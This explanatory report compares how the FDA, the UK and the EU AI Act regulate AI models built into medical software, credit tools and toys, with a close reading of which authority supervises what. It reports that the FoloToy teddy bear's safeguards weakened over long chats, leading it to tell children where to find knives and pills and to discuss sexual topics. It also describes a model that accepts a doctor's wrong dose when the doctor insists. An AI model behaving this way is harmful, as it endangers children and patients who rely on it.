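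The participants identified verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "screen", "assess" and "prescribe", but agreed that context matters more than any single word. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice if the person receiving it takes medicine for obesity. They also warned companies against names like "Clinical Companion" for products that are not clinical.

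Workshop participants gave little weight to disclaimers. They thought that if a model outputs "You have this disease", a notice that it is no substitute for a doctor does not keep the product outside medical device law. In their view, whether the law applies should depend on what the product does and the risks it poses. They were less concerned about "You may have this disease", because it leaves the decision to the user.

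That last distinction seems too easy to exploit. A company could instruct its model to put "may" in every diagnosis, and a worried user might still act on the answer. The distinction also fits poorly with the participants' own view that function and risk should matter more than wording.

The participants suggested that makers of products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" that explains why their product isn't a device and how they keep it from becoming one. The MHRA would not enforce these statements, because it has no authority over products that are not devices.

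Strict limits on regulated products can also push users toward unregulated ones. If Numan stops Nu from answering medical questions, a customer can put the same questions to a general-purpose chatbot. The workshop's participants therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether, but they did not say who should make the providers comply.

### Medical answers without a medical purpose

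*Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular language models could be induced to give the kind of advice that would make a decision-support program a medical device. Neither provider had FDA authorisation for this use. Both models readily gave such advice across a range of medical scenarios.

The study is good evidence that a general-purpose model no regulator has examined can do a regulated product's work. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers set out to elicit such answers. They also tested models from early 2025 or before. Newer models are more capable, and providers may have changed how the models respond to medical questions.

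Companies that declare a medical purpose have made slow progress by comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, apparently none of them generative. In March the FDA had granted "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative application for patients. This status speeds up a review but does not approve the product.

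A company that builds a chatbot to give patients treatment advice must satisfy the FDA, but a provider whose general-purpose chatbot gives patients the same advice need not, as long as it hasn't offered the chatbot for that purpose. This difference is hard to defend on safety grounds. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that providers tell people not to use general-purpose models for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

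Some authors would close this gap by looking at what a model does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that language models that provide therapy-like functions should count as medical devices, and cites documented harms, including suicides. Martin and Peile, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, think the existing test is enough for at least one product. They argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, already includes diagnosing people from their symptoms, so the FDA should oversee it.

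Martin and Peile's approach is easier to apply. OpenAI has chosen to offer a service for health, so the FDA can ask what that service is for and what evidence supports it. A test based purely on function would make an ordinary chatbot a device for every illness its users mention, and the FDA would be asking its provider to prove that one product is safe and effective across the whole of medicine. The FDA matches its requirements to a product's risk, and it has acknowledged that this is difficult if the intended use isn't well defined.

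According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want Congress to give the FDA new powers, or to involve other agencies as well. Others would regulate generative AI more like a health professional than a device, and still others think the existing powers are flexible enough.

### Safety components in the European Union

The EU faces a similar question about AI built into lifts, toys and other products. Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU product laws and must be assessed by an outside body. The dose software would itself be a product. Whether AI inside another product is high-risk depends largely on what "safety component" means.

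The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition in July. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

1. Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
2. Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

Under the AI Act, the provider of the finished AI system determines its intended purpose. This provider will often be the integrator, and not necessarily the company that developed the model. The legislators added that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product. They also excluded systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance.

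In a lift, for example, AI that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but AI that predicts demand to shorten waiting times does not. The demand-prediction system could still be a safety component if a fault in it might make the lift move with its doors open.

The EU said it made the change because companies could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, and because the high-risk rules could come to cover systems that did not pose enough risk to justify them.

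Trade unions fear that the definition will become too narrow. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI detects people and applies the emergency brake. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, they warn that narrowing the definition any further could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. They also object to a separate change that took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules.

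The definition's current wording seems to cover such a brake, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Even if the manufacturer called it "driver assistance", the second part of the definition should still apply, because people could be hurt if the brake failed. The unions have more reason to worry about how companies will use the first part. A company that describes its system as a convenience can plausibly argue that the rules don't apply, and an authority may have to show that a failure would be dangerous before it can reject that argument.

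### The FoloToy bear

FoloToy made the intended use of its talking bear, Kumma, clear. Its website called the bear "the perfect friend for both kids and adults", according to *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reported that the bear cost $99, was made in China and was sold by a company based in Singapore. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

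The consumer group PIRG tested Kumma and two other AI toys and published its findings on 13 November 2025. All three gave some worrying answers, but Futurism's *Come to Bear* described Kumma as by far the worst. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* and Fox Business report that it told testers where to find matches, knives, pills and plastic bags, and discussed sexual topics including bondage.

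A tester who asked only a few questions would probably have missed this and could have concluded that the safeguards worked, but a child may talk to a favourite toy for hours.

Several kinds of law applied to the bear, but none required anyone to examine its conversation before sale.

Toy-safety law deals mainly with physical dangers such as choking, lead and small parts. The Consumer Product Safety Commission refuses to regulate content, so it would not cover the sexual conversations. The advice about matches is a less clear case, because a burn is a physical injury even if a toy's words led to it.

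Consumer-protection law does cover a company's claims, so the Federal Trade Commission could argue that selling a bear as a child's perfect friend is deceptive when the bear gives such answers. But this law does not require a toy maker to submit its product for testing before selling it, and senators were still urging the commission to investigate AI toys four months after PIRG's report. The main federal law on children's online privacy covers the collection of children's data, not what a toy tells them.

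AI law added little. The United States had no general federal AI law in November 2025, and New York's ban on chatbot toys came later. In the EU, the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products won't apply until August 2028. Even then, a toy maker could say that its toy's conversation is entertainment and has no safety function. A regulator would have to argue that an answer about lighting matches is a malfunction that endangers the child, and the new definition does not settle whether it is.

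OpenAI reacted faster than any authority. It suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear and began a safety audit.

Ars Technica also reports that OpenAI requires companies that aim its technology at children to comply with child-protection, safety and privacy laws and to obtain parental consent. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension. When reporters later asked about a second toy maker, Alilo, OpenAI had to investigate whether that company was using its models.

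### How far other law fills the gap

One reply is that a product can be subject to law even if no regulator examines it in advance. FoloToy had a contract with OpenAI, made claims that consumer law covers, and could face a lawsuit if its bear led to an injury. These controls apply whatever purpose a company declares, so a company is less likely to avoid them with a disclaimer. Relying on them also means that companies don't have to seek approval for thousands of harmless products.

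The contract helped OpenAI cut off the bear's maker within a day, faster than most regulators could have acted. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had tested the toy and published the results. A provider also decides for itself which breaches to pursue, and it cannot cut off a toy maker that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers.

Liability gives companies a reason to test products before anyone gets hurt, but a family usually can't sue until there has been an injury. They must then show that the product caused it, and may have to work out whether the fault was in the model or in what the toy maker added. A judgment against a small company in another country may be difficult to collect. If the child was frightened but not physically hurt, the claim would probably be even harder to win.

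These remedies work best when people can recognise the problem. PIRG's testers knew that a teddy bear should not discuss bondage or explain where to find knives. But a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine may have no way to tell a dangerous dose from a safe one, and if the patient becomes ill, the family may blame the disease. Then no one complains or sues, and the provider has no reason to suspend anyone. For errors like these, contracts and lawsuits are a poor substitute for a reviewer who checks the doses before patients rely on them.

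## How the European Union divides the model from the product

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, even those that nobody has offered for a medical, financial or other regulated purpose. Either the Commission or a national authority is responsible for an AI system, depending on who made the system and what kind of product it belongs to.

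The current division dates from 27 July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and amended the AI Act.

### One supervisor for every model

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of model providers, and the Commission must assign this work to its AI Office. A national authority cannot fine a model provider for breaking these rules, but it can ask the Commission to act if the authority's own work requires it (*Article 88*, in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act). Integrators can also lodge complaints through the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

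Model providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026.

The over-agreeable model behind the dose software, the credit assistant and the toy would therefore have a single supervisor in the EU, the AI Office. The Office may not be able to make the provider correct the fault, because it enforces particular duties and has no general mandate to improve models. The strictest duties apply to the most advanced models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security as examples. A model that endorses one doctor's mistake does not clearly pose a systemic risk, although the same fault across thousands of hospitals might.

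Providers also lack an official technical standard. The law presumes that a company complies if it meets a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not yet requested a standard for models. The Commission refers providers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them the same presumption of compliance.

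### Which systems the AI Office supervises

By default, national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems. They check products already on the market and can restrict or recall them. Article 75 gives some systems to the AI Office instead. The European Commission's *Article 75*, a consolidated text that includes the July amendments, comes down to three questions:

1. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. If so, the AI Office supervises the system, whoever developed the model.
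2. If not, did the same provider develop both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or did two companies in the same undertaking (broadly, the same corporate group)? If neither is true, a national authority supervises the system.
3. If one provider or group did develop both, does an exception apply? If so, a national authority supervises the system. Otherwise the AI Office does.

The AI Office will usually supervise a model provider's own chatbot. The provider cannot avoid this by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot, because the July amendments extended the rule to companies in the same undertaking. It also cannot avoid this by using the model only in its own products. The Future of Life Institute explains that a provider also places a model on the EU market when it builds the model into its own system and sells that system there.

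Even where one company made both the model and the system, national authorities remain responsible for:

- AI systems related to products that the EU laws in Annex I cover, such as medical devices, toys and cars
- safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, insofar as those systems fall under Article 74(6)
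- systems that help courts to research facts and law, or to apply the law to a case.

Even with these exceptions, the AI Office supervises many high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk because of how people use it. Article 75 exempts critical infrastructure and the administration of justice by name, but not biometrics, education or employment. The AI Office therefore supervises a facial-recognition system or a tool for screening job applicants if the provider builds it on its own model. The same is true of a system meant to influence how people vote, because the exception for justice does not cover elections.

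The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions appears to contain a drafting mistake. It depends on Article 74(6), but in the European Commission's *Article 74* that paragraph mentions only financial institutions. Police and border systems appear in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception could not cover a police system. A court might instead apply the cross-reference only to financial institutions, which would better fit the legislators' aim of leaving specialised supervision with national authorities.

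The exception covers only systems that these bodies provide. If a model provider builds a system on its own model and sells it to a police force, the AI Office supervises the provider. A national authority supervises the police force, because the AI Office can supervise a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking.

The European Parliament and Council explained the division in recital 31 of the amending law. They wanted supervision to be more coherent, clear and effective, and cited the reach of AI systems whose models the Commission already oversees. They kept national authorities in charge of certain systems mainly because these already had specialised supervisors.

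Lawmakers gave the AI Office responsibility for AI in very large platforms for a similar reason, since the Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act against those platforms. The assessment of AI in a platform starts with the risk assessments and audits that this act requires. Officials may use information from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission does not have a single pool of evidence even though it enforces both laws.

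None of the exceptions applies to very large platforms. If such a platform contained a tool for scoring borrowers, the AI Office would supervise the tool's provider even if an unrelated company made the model.

Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems, such as an office chatbot that a bank could also use to assess borrowers. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a chatbot breaks the Act's requirements, they must evaluate it with the AI Office and inform their counterparts in other countries. This will matter mostly for chatbots built on another company's model, since the AI Office is already responsible for chatbots that model providers make themselves.

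### Asking the AI Office to act

Suppose a national authority receives complaints about a hiring tool that a model provider built on its own model. The authority cannot open a case against the provider under the AI Act, but it can ask the AI Office to do so under Article 75(2a). It sends the request through the country's single point of contact, an authority that handles communication with the Commission. The request must include the company's name, a description of the facts, the provisions at issue and good reasons for suspecting a breach.

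The AI Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point, without disclosing confidential information.

Article 75 sets no consequence if the AI Office replies late, whereas a default applies if the FDA misses its 60-day limit for choosing a lead center. If the AI Office refuses, the case does not return to the national authority. The authority could still act against an employer that uses the hiring tool, which might protect applicants in that country but leave the tool on sale elsewhere.

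If the AI Office takes the case, it can order the company to explain the system and give access to it, inspect the company's premises and seal its records. It can also make the company's promises legally binding, impose fines, and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. Before taking a system off a country's market, it must notify that country's authority.

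The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale, but it must delegate the work to notified bodies, which are independent testing organisations. These assessments will mainly concern biometric systems, because Article 75 leaves most medical devices and other Annex I products to national authorities.

### Products with their own safety laws

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists the product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, protective equipment and medical devices. Section B includes those on cars, farm vehicles, aviation security, ships' equipment, railways and, since July, machinery.

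For high-risk AI in a Section A product, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. The authority that already enforces the product law enforces the AI Act too. A country may choose a different authority in appropriate circumstances, but must then make sure the two authorities coordinate.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to high-risk AI in a Section B product. For example, if a carmaker uses a general-purpose model in a system that decides when to brake, the Act's rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight do not bind the carmaker directly. The carmaker will have to meet corresponding requirements when the Commission writes them into vehicle law, which vehicle authorities enforce.

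The exception in Article 75 covers both sections, so a carmaker that trained its own model would still answer to a national authority for the braking system. The sections differ in which law that authority applies. Only the AI Office could enforce the duties attached to the model.

### When an integrator becomes the provider

The Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* defines providers to include companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The medical-software company, the bank's supplier and the toy maker are therefore normally providers from the start, even though none of them trained the model.

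A company that did not develop a system can also become its provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company does any of the following:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

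A bank that buys an office chatbot and repurposes it to evaluate borrowers would become the provider of a high-risk system. The company that sold the chatbot would no longer count as the provider of that system, though it might still have to help the bank comply. If the seller had also developed the model, it would keep its duties as a model provider.

Article 25(3) sets a separate rule for high-risk safety components of Section A products. If a lift manufacturer buys AI that stops the doors from closing on passengers and sells it with the lift under its own name, the manufacturer is the AI's provider. It is also the provider if it adds the AI under its own name after selling the lift.

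These rules can make Article 75 difficult to apply, because the provider is not always the developer. Suppose a model provider develops a hiring tool on its own model, and a recruitment firm resells the tool under its own name. The recruitment firm becomes the tool's provider. The AI Office could remain responsible because the same company developed both the model and the tool, or a national authority could take over because that company is no longer the tool's provider. The second reading seems more natural, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

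### The three products under EU rules

If a company other than the model provider makes the dose software, that company is the software's provider. The software is a medical device, and if an outside body must assess it before sale, it is also high-risk under the AI Act. The national medical-device authority then supervises it. If the model provider made the dose software itself, the AI Office would normally be responsible for both the model and the software, but an exception for Annex I products keeps the software with the medical-device authority.

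The credit assistant is high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals; Annex III does not include loans to companies. If an outside vendor builds it on another company's model and sells it to a bank, Article 74 makes the bank's financial supervisor responsible, as long as the bank's use is directly connected with its financial services. The supervisor could then have to investigate a software firm it has never licensed. If the vendor also sold the tool to landlords to check tenants' finances, a different authority would normally supervise that use.

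If the model provider makes the credit assistant, the authority changes to the AI Office, which supervises the provider because the model and the system come from the same company. The exception for financial institutions does not apply, because the provider isn't one. The financial supervisor oversees the bank's use of the assistant.

A bank that builds its credit assistant on someone else's model is both provider and deployer of the assistant, and its financial supervisor is responsible for it in both roles. The financial supervisor remains responsible for the assistant if the bank trained the general-purpose model itself, because the exception was written for that situation, but the AI Office would still supervise the model.

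Which regulator is responsible for the toy depends on whether its AI is high-risk. The toy-safety authority is responsible if the AI is a safety component and the toy needs an outside assessment because of risks to health or safety. A toy that connects to the internet also comes under the EU's radio-equipment law. Since July, however, a product's AI is not high-risk merely because the product needs an outside assessment for radio interference that poses no danger to health or safety.

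If the toy's AI is not high-risk, Article 74 does not assign it to the toy-safety authority. Each country decides which authority enforces the parts of the Act that still apply. These include the ban on harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as one of nine prohibited practices.

National authorities supervise the AI in a toy even if the model provider builds the toy, because the exception for Annex I products covers AI related to toys whether or not it is high-risk. The AI Office could therefore supervise a company's chatbot on a child's phone, while a national authority supervised the same chatbot inside that company's teddy bear.

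The table shows who enforces the AI Act in each case, assuming that countries keep the default authorities.

| Product | Model | Product, if its maker uses another company's model | Product, if one company makes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose software | AI Office | Medical-device authority | Medical-device authority |
| Credit assistant that a bank buys | AI Office | Financial supervisor | AI Office for the maker, financial supervisor for the bank |
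| Credit assistant that a bank builds | AI Office | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| Talking toy | AI Office | Toy-safety authority if high-risk, otherwise an authority the country chooses | The same |

Much of this supervision has yet to begin. The high-risk rules will apply to the credit assistant from 2 December 2027, and to the dose software and the toy from 2 August 2028. Until then, medical-device, banking and toy-safety authorities rely mainly on the laws they already enforce.

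### Ownership in place of primary mode of action

Under Article 75, unlike under the FDA's test, it does not matter which part of a product contributes most. The medical-device authority supervises the dose software whether the model works out the dose itself or only puts into words the result of the company's own formula.

This makes the EU's test easier to apply. A company knows whether it developed the model and can usually tell which product law covers its product. It does not need to have experts decide which of two actions matters more, or submit a 15-page request to find out who its regulator is.

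A change of ownership can change the regulator. If the model provider bought the firm that sells the credit assistant, the AI Office would take over from the financial supervisor in overseeing the firm's duties, even if the software stayed the same. If the firm later switched to an unrelated company's model, the financial supervisor would be responsible again.

A reasonable argument for using ownership in this way is that when one company makes both the model and the product, one authority can ask it about both, and the company cannot blame a supplier for problems. The drawback is that AI specialists may have to judge whether a tool assesses borrowers properly, while the people who know lending best oversee only the bank.

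This advantage also doesn't extend to the dose software. Even if one company makes both the model and the software, the AI Office supervises the model and the medical-device authority supervises the product. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's lead center. The medical-device authority can ask the AI Office to act against the model provider or to obtain information about the model, but it cannot decide what should happen to the model.

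Under both approaches, the choice of authority does not change the legal requirements. A credit assistant, for example, must meet the same high-risk rules whether the AI Office or a financial supervisor enforces them.

### Whether the authorities are ready

The AI Office supervises every general-purpose model on the EU market, the systems that model providers build for themselves and the AI in very large platforms. It also answers requests from 27 countries. The European Parliament and Council were evidently worried about its capacity to do all this. In the amending law, they called for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise and required that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but they set no minimum number of staff and left the money to the EU's usual budget procedure.

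The law lets the AI Office hire outside experts and ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf. Companies pay notified bodies directly for assessments before sale. The AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules, although the fines it imposes on providers of AI systems go into the EU's general budget. These measures should help with individual cases, but the AI Office still needs people who can decide which models to investigate and judge what the experts find.

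Countries have been slow to set up their national authorities, which they had to designate by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, Marcelin counted only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points, and noted researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven because so much of it remains with national authorities.

That count makes the situation look somewhat worse than it was, because Denmark, Finland and Hungary had already chosen their authorities but were missing from the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. In June the Future of Life Institute found that nine countries had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, one to supervise the market and one to oversee the testing bodies. Twelve had made partial progress. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

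Ireland moved faster. Euronews (2025) reported in September that the Irish government had named some 15 authorities and considered itself fully ready. However, it was still planning the national AI office that would coordinate them.

The Commission can start legal proceedings against countries that miss the deadline. The EU has also given them more time, postponing the high-risk rules partly because countries were slow to create national authorities and partly because standards were missing. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for AI systems, on quality management.

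The delays matter less for products that already have a regulator. Austria must have an authority for medical devices whatever it does about the AI Act, and Article 74 makes that authority responsible for the dose software by default. No existing authority is responsible by default for hiring tools, or for a talking toy whose AI is not high-risk.

A country also needs a single point of contact to use the referral procedure, which has a four-month deadline. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the German one in *Single Point of Contact* as the Commission's sole contact in the country. An authority in a country without one could still write to the AI Office under Article 75a, which does not mention contact points, but that article sets no deadline for a reply.

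## How a reviewer learns about a model made by another company

An FDA reviewer assessing the dose software would want to know what data the provider used to train the model, how it tested the model and where the model tends to fail. This information often has to come from the provider, because the medical-software company applying to the FDA doesn't have it. But the provider has trade secrets to protect and no application of its own before the agency.

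Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, lists this among the FDA's concerns about generative AI, because device makers can then find it hard to ensure their own products are safe.

The FDA first tried asking the applicant about the model. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency asks companies to explain how they obtained any pre-trained model and what data went into it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The draft does not make clear what a company should do if it cannot get that information.

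### How a master file works

The FDA has long handled this problem for physical components. A company that makes gel capsules may not want its customers to know the ingredients or the manufacturing process, but the FDA needs this information to assess a medicine sold in those capsules. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, made this comparison in an interview with the trade publication MedTech Dive.

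The capsule maker can put the information in a master file, which the FDA keeps confidential and which other companies may rely on without seeing:

1. The capsule maker sends the FDA a file describing what the capsules contain and how it makes them. It doesn't need a product of its own under review.
2. The FDA keeps the file but does not approve it, and ordinarily doesn't assess it until another company's application refers to it.
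3. The capsule maker signs a letter allowing a particular drug company to refer to the file, and the drug company includes the letter in its application.
4. The FDA's reviewer reads the file alongside the application. The drug company does not see the contents.
5. If the reviewer finds a problem in the file, the FDA takes it up with the capsule maker. The drug company learns that there is a problem, but not the confidential details, and may have to wait for its approval.

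Suppliers have used master files for decades to cover drug ingredients and packaging, as well as materials, components and manufacturing processes for medical devices. One file can support many applications, so a supplier doesn't have to explain its process again for each customer.

Filing is voluntary, but a capsule maker has a strong reason to file, because drug companies will buy from someone else if its secrecy delays their approvals.

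### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, whether model providers could use master files too. The paper also covers how to judge the risk of generative AI devices and how to test them. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change policy. The FDA took no position on whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

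The FDA may not issue draft or binding policy soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

**Risk.** The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts: it may give information without directing anyone, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely alone. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports some of the agency's examples:

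| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising a patient how to adjust their insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This approach is better than the British workshop's leniency towards answers that include "may", because a company cannot get around it by instructing the model to hedge.

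The grid is less helpful to a company that wants to know what it must prove. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. The grid also doesn't help a company decide whether its software is a device.

**Testing.** A generative product can receive more kinds of question than anyone could test. The FDA therefore looked to the way doctors qualify: examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgment on a sample of cases, and the doctor then practises under supervision. For a device, the equivalent of the exam would be benchmarking, which means running the product through a large set of prepared cases. The FDA proposes ten areas to test, and a company would choose those that fit its product's use and risk. Innolitics lists several that apply to the dose software:

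- calculating doses from a patient's weight and kidney function
- recognising drug interactions and reasons not to give a medicine
- admitting uncertainty instead of answering with false confidence
- giving consistent answers when a tester repeats or rephrases a question
- working equally well for different groups of patients.

The company would set the pass marks in advance, and the experts judging the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether outside organisations could run parts of the assessment and maintain the test data.

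A second stage, clinical confirmation, would show how the product performs in real or realistic use. A company might run the software on past patients' records, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. In a "shadow deployment", the software would run on current patients' cases, but the hospital would hide its outputs from the staff treating them. Some products would need a full prospective study, which follows patients from the start, but the FDA does not expect to require one every time.

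Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier step, because its paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Design requirements are a company's written account of what the device has to do, and the company's pass marks should follow from them. For the dose software, someone has to decide how often it may be wrong, and by how much, before anyone can judge whether a test score is good enough.

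**Monitoring.** The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. For example, companies could repeat the benchmarks at intervals or have independent clinicians check a sample of real answers. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that studies before sale cover only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered similar arrangements for other devices but has been reluctant to use them in practice.

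The trade-off seems reasonable for the milder half of the grid. It is harder to defend for the dose software, because a patient can be harmed before anyone reviews the sample that would have revealed the error.

### A master file for models

Throughout the paper, the FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product as hospitals or patients would use it, and "not the foundation model standing alone". Testing that product can provide much of what a reviewer needs, but not all of it. For example, if the test cases also appeared in the model's training data, the model may reproduce answers from that data, and a high score would be weak evidence of how it handles a new patient. The FDA identifies this problem, called data contamination, as a weakness of public benchmarks. The integrator cannot rule it out without information from the model provider.

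This is where a foundation-model master file would help. The FDA had already suggested one in 2024, when Innolitics consulted it about a model that would form part of another company's device. Under the new proposal, a model provider or a cloud platform could send the FDA confidential information about a model, and a device maker could refer to it with permission. According to Hall Render, the file might contain:

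- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- the uses the provider supports, and the model's known limitations and failures
- its results on healthcare tests, including results for different groups of patients
- its safety measures
- whether the provider keeps logs that an auditor could check
- what the provider promises to do when it updates the model.

Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also reports. The device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective with its own settings, users and purpose.

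The known failures on this list are probably more useful to a reviewer than the model's architecture. A capsule's ingredients help a chemist predict how it will dissolve, but nobody can work out from a model's architecture whether it will suggest the right dose for a patient with failing kidneys. Known failures show the reviewer what to test. If the provider has found that its model often accepts a wrong figure when a user insists on it, the reviewer could ask the medical-software company to run cases in which a doctor proposes a dangerous dose and defends it.

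The quality of that information depends on the provider's own research. A provider that never looked for over-agreeable behaviour in medical conversations would have nothing to report, and a reviewer could mistake the empty entry for evidence that the model doesn't behave that way.

Confidentiality also means that the FDA would know about the model's failures while the device maker, which is responsible for guarding against them, might not. The reviewer can ask for a particular test without saying why, but the device maker would design a better product if it knew about the weakness from the start. A master file can therefore supplement the information a provider gives its customers, but is a poor replacement for that information.

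The FDA recognises that providers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks providers could use such disclosures to win medical customers. That may persuade a company that specialises in healthcare models, but a large provider with customers across industries depends far less on the maker of the dose software than a capsule maker depends on drug companies.

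### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. Their reason, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), is that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a strong argument against leaving hospitals to find the faults, but it is less clear how it applies when one company makes the tool and another makes the model, since each can evaluate things that the other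 cannot.

Industry's comments focused on how the FDA would use its framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the views of device makers, healthcare systems and model providers, among others. The Chamber supports the risk grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that small differences in description could lead to very different requirements. It objects to testing for general "competency", which might imply human-like ability, and would rather companies show that a device performs particular tasks. It also asks the FDA not to assume that software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians.

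The Chamber is right that a test should match the task. A good score on general medical knowledge would not show that the dose software can adjust an antibiotic for a patient on dialysis. But software for patients carries an extra risk, because a patient often cannot recognise a bad answer.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that there should be more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. A master file would not provide that oversight for an ordinary chatbot, because it matters only when someone applies to sell a medical device, and the chatbot's provider has no reason to apply.

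The disagreement about the FDA's powers began before the paper was published. After the agency's 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

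### What EU law requires providers to disclose

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act make some disclosure compulsory. They differ in who receives the information or when.

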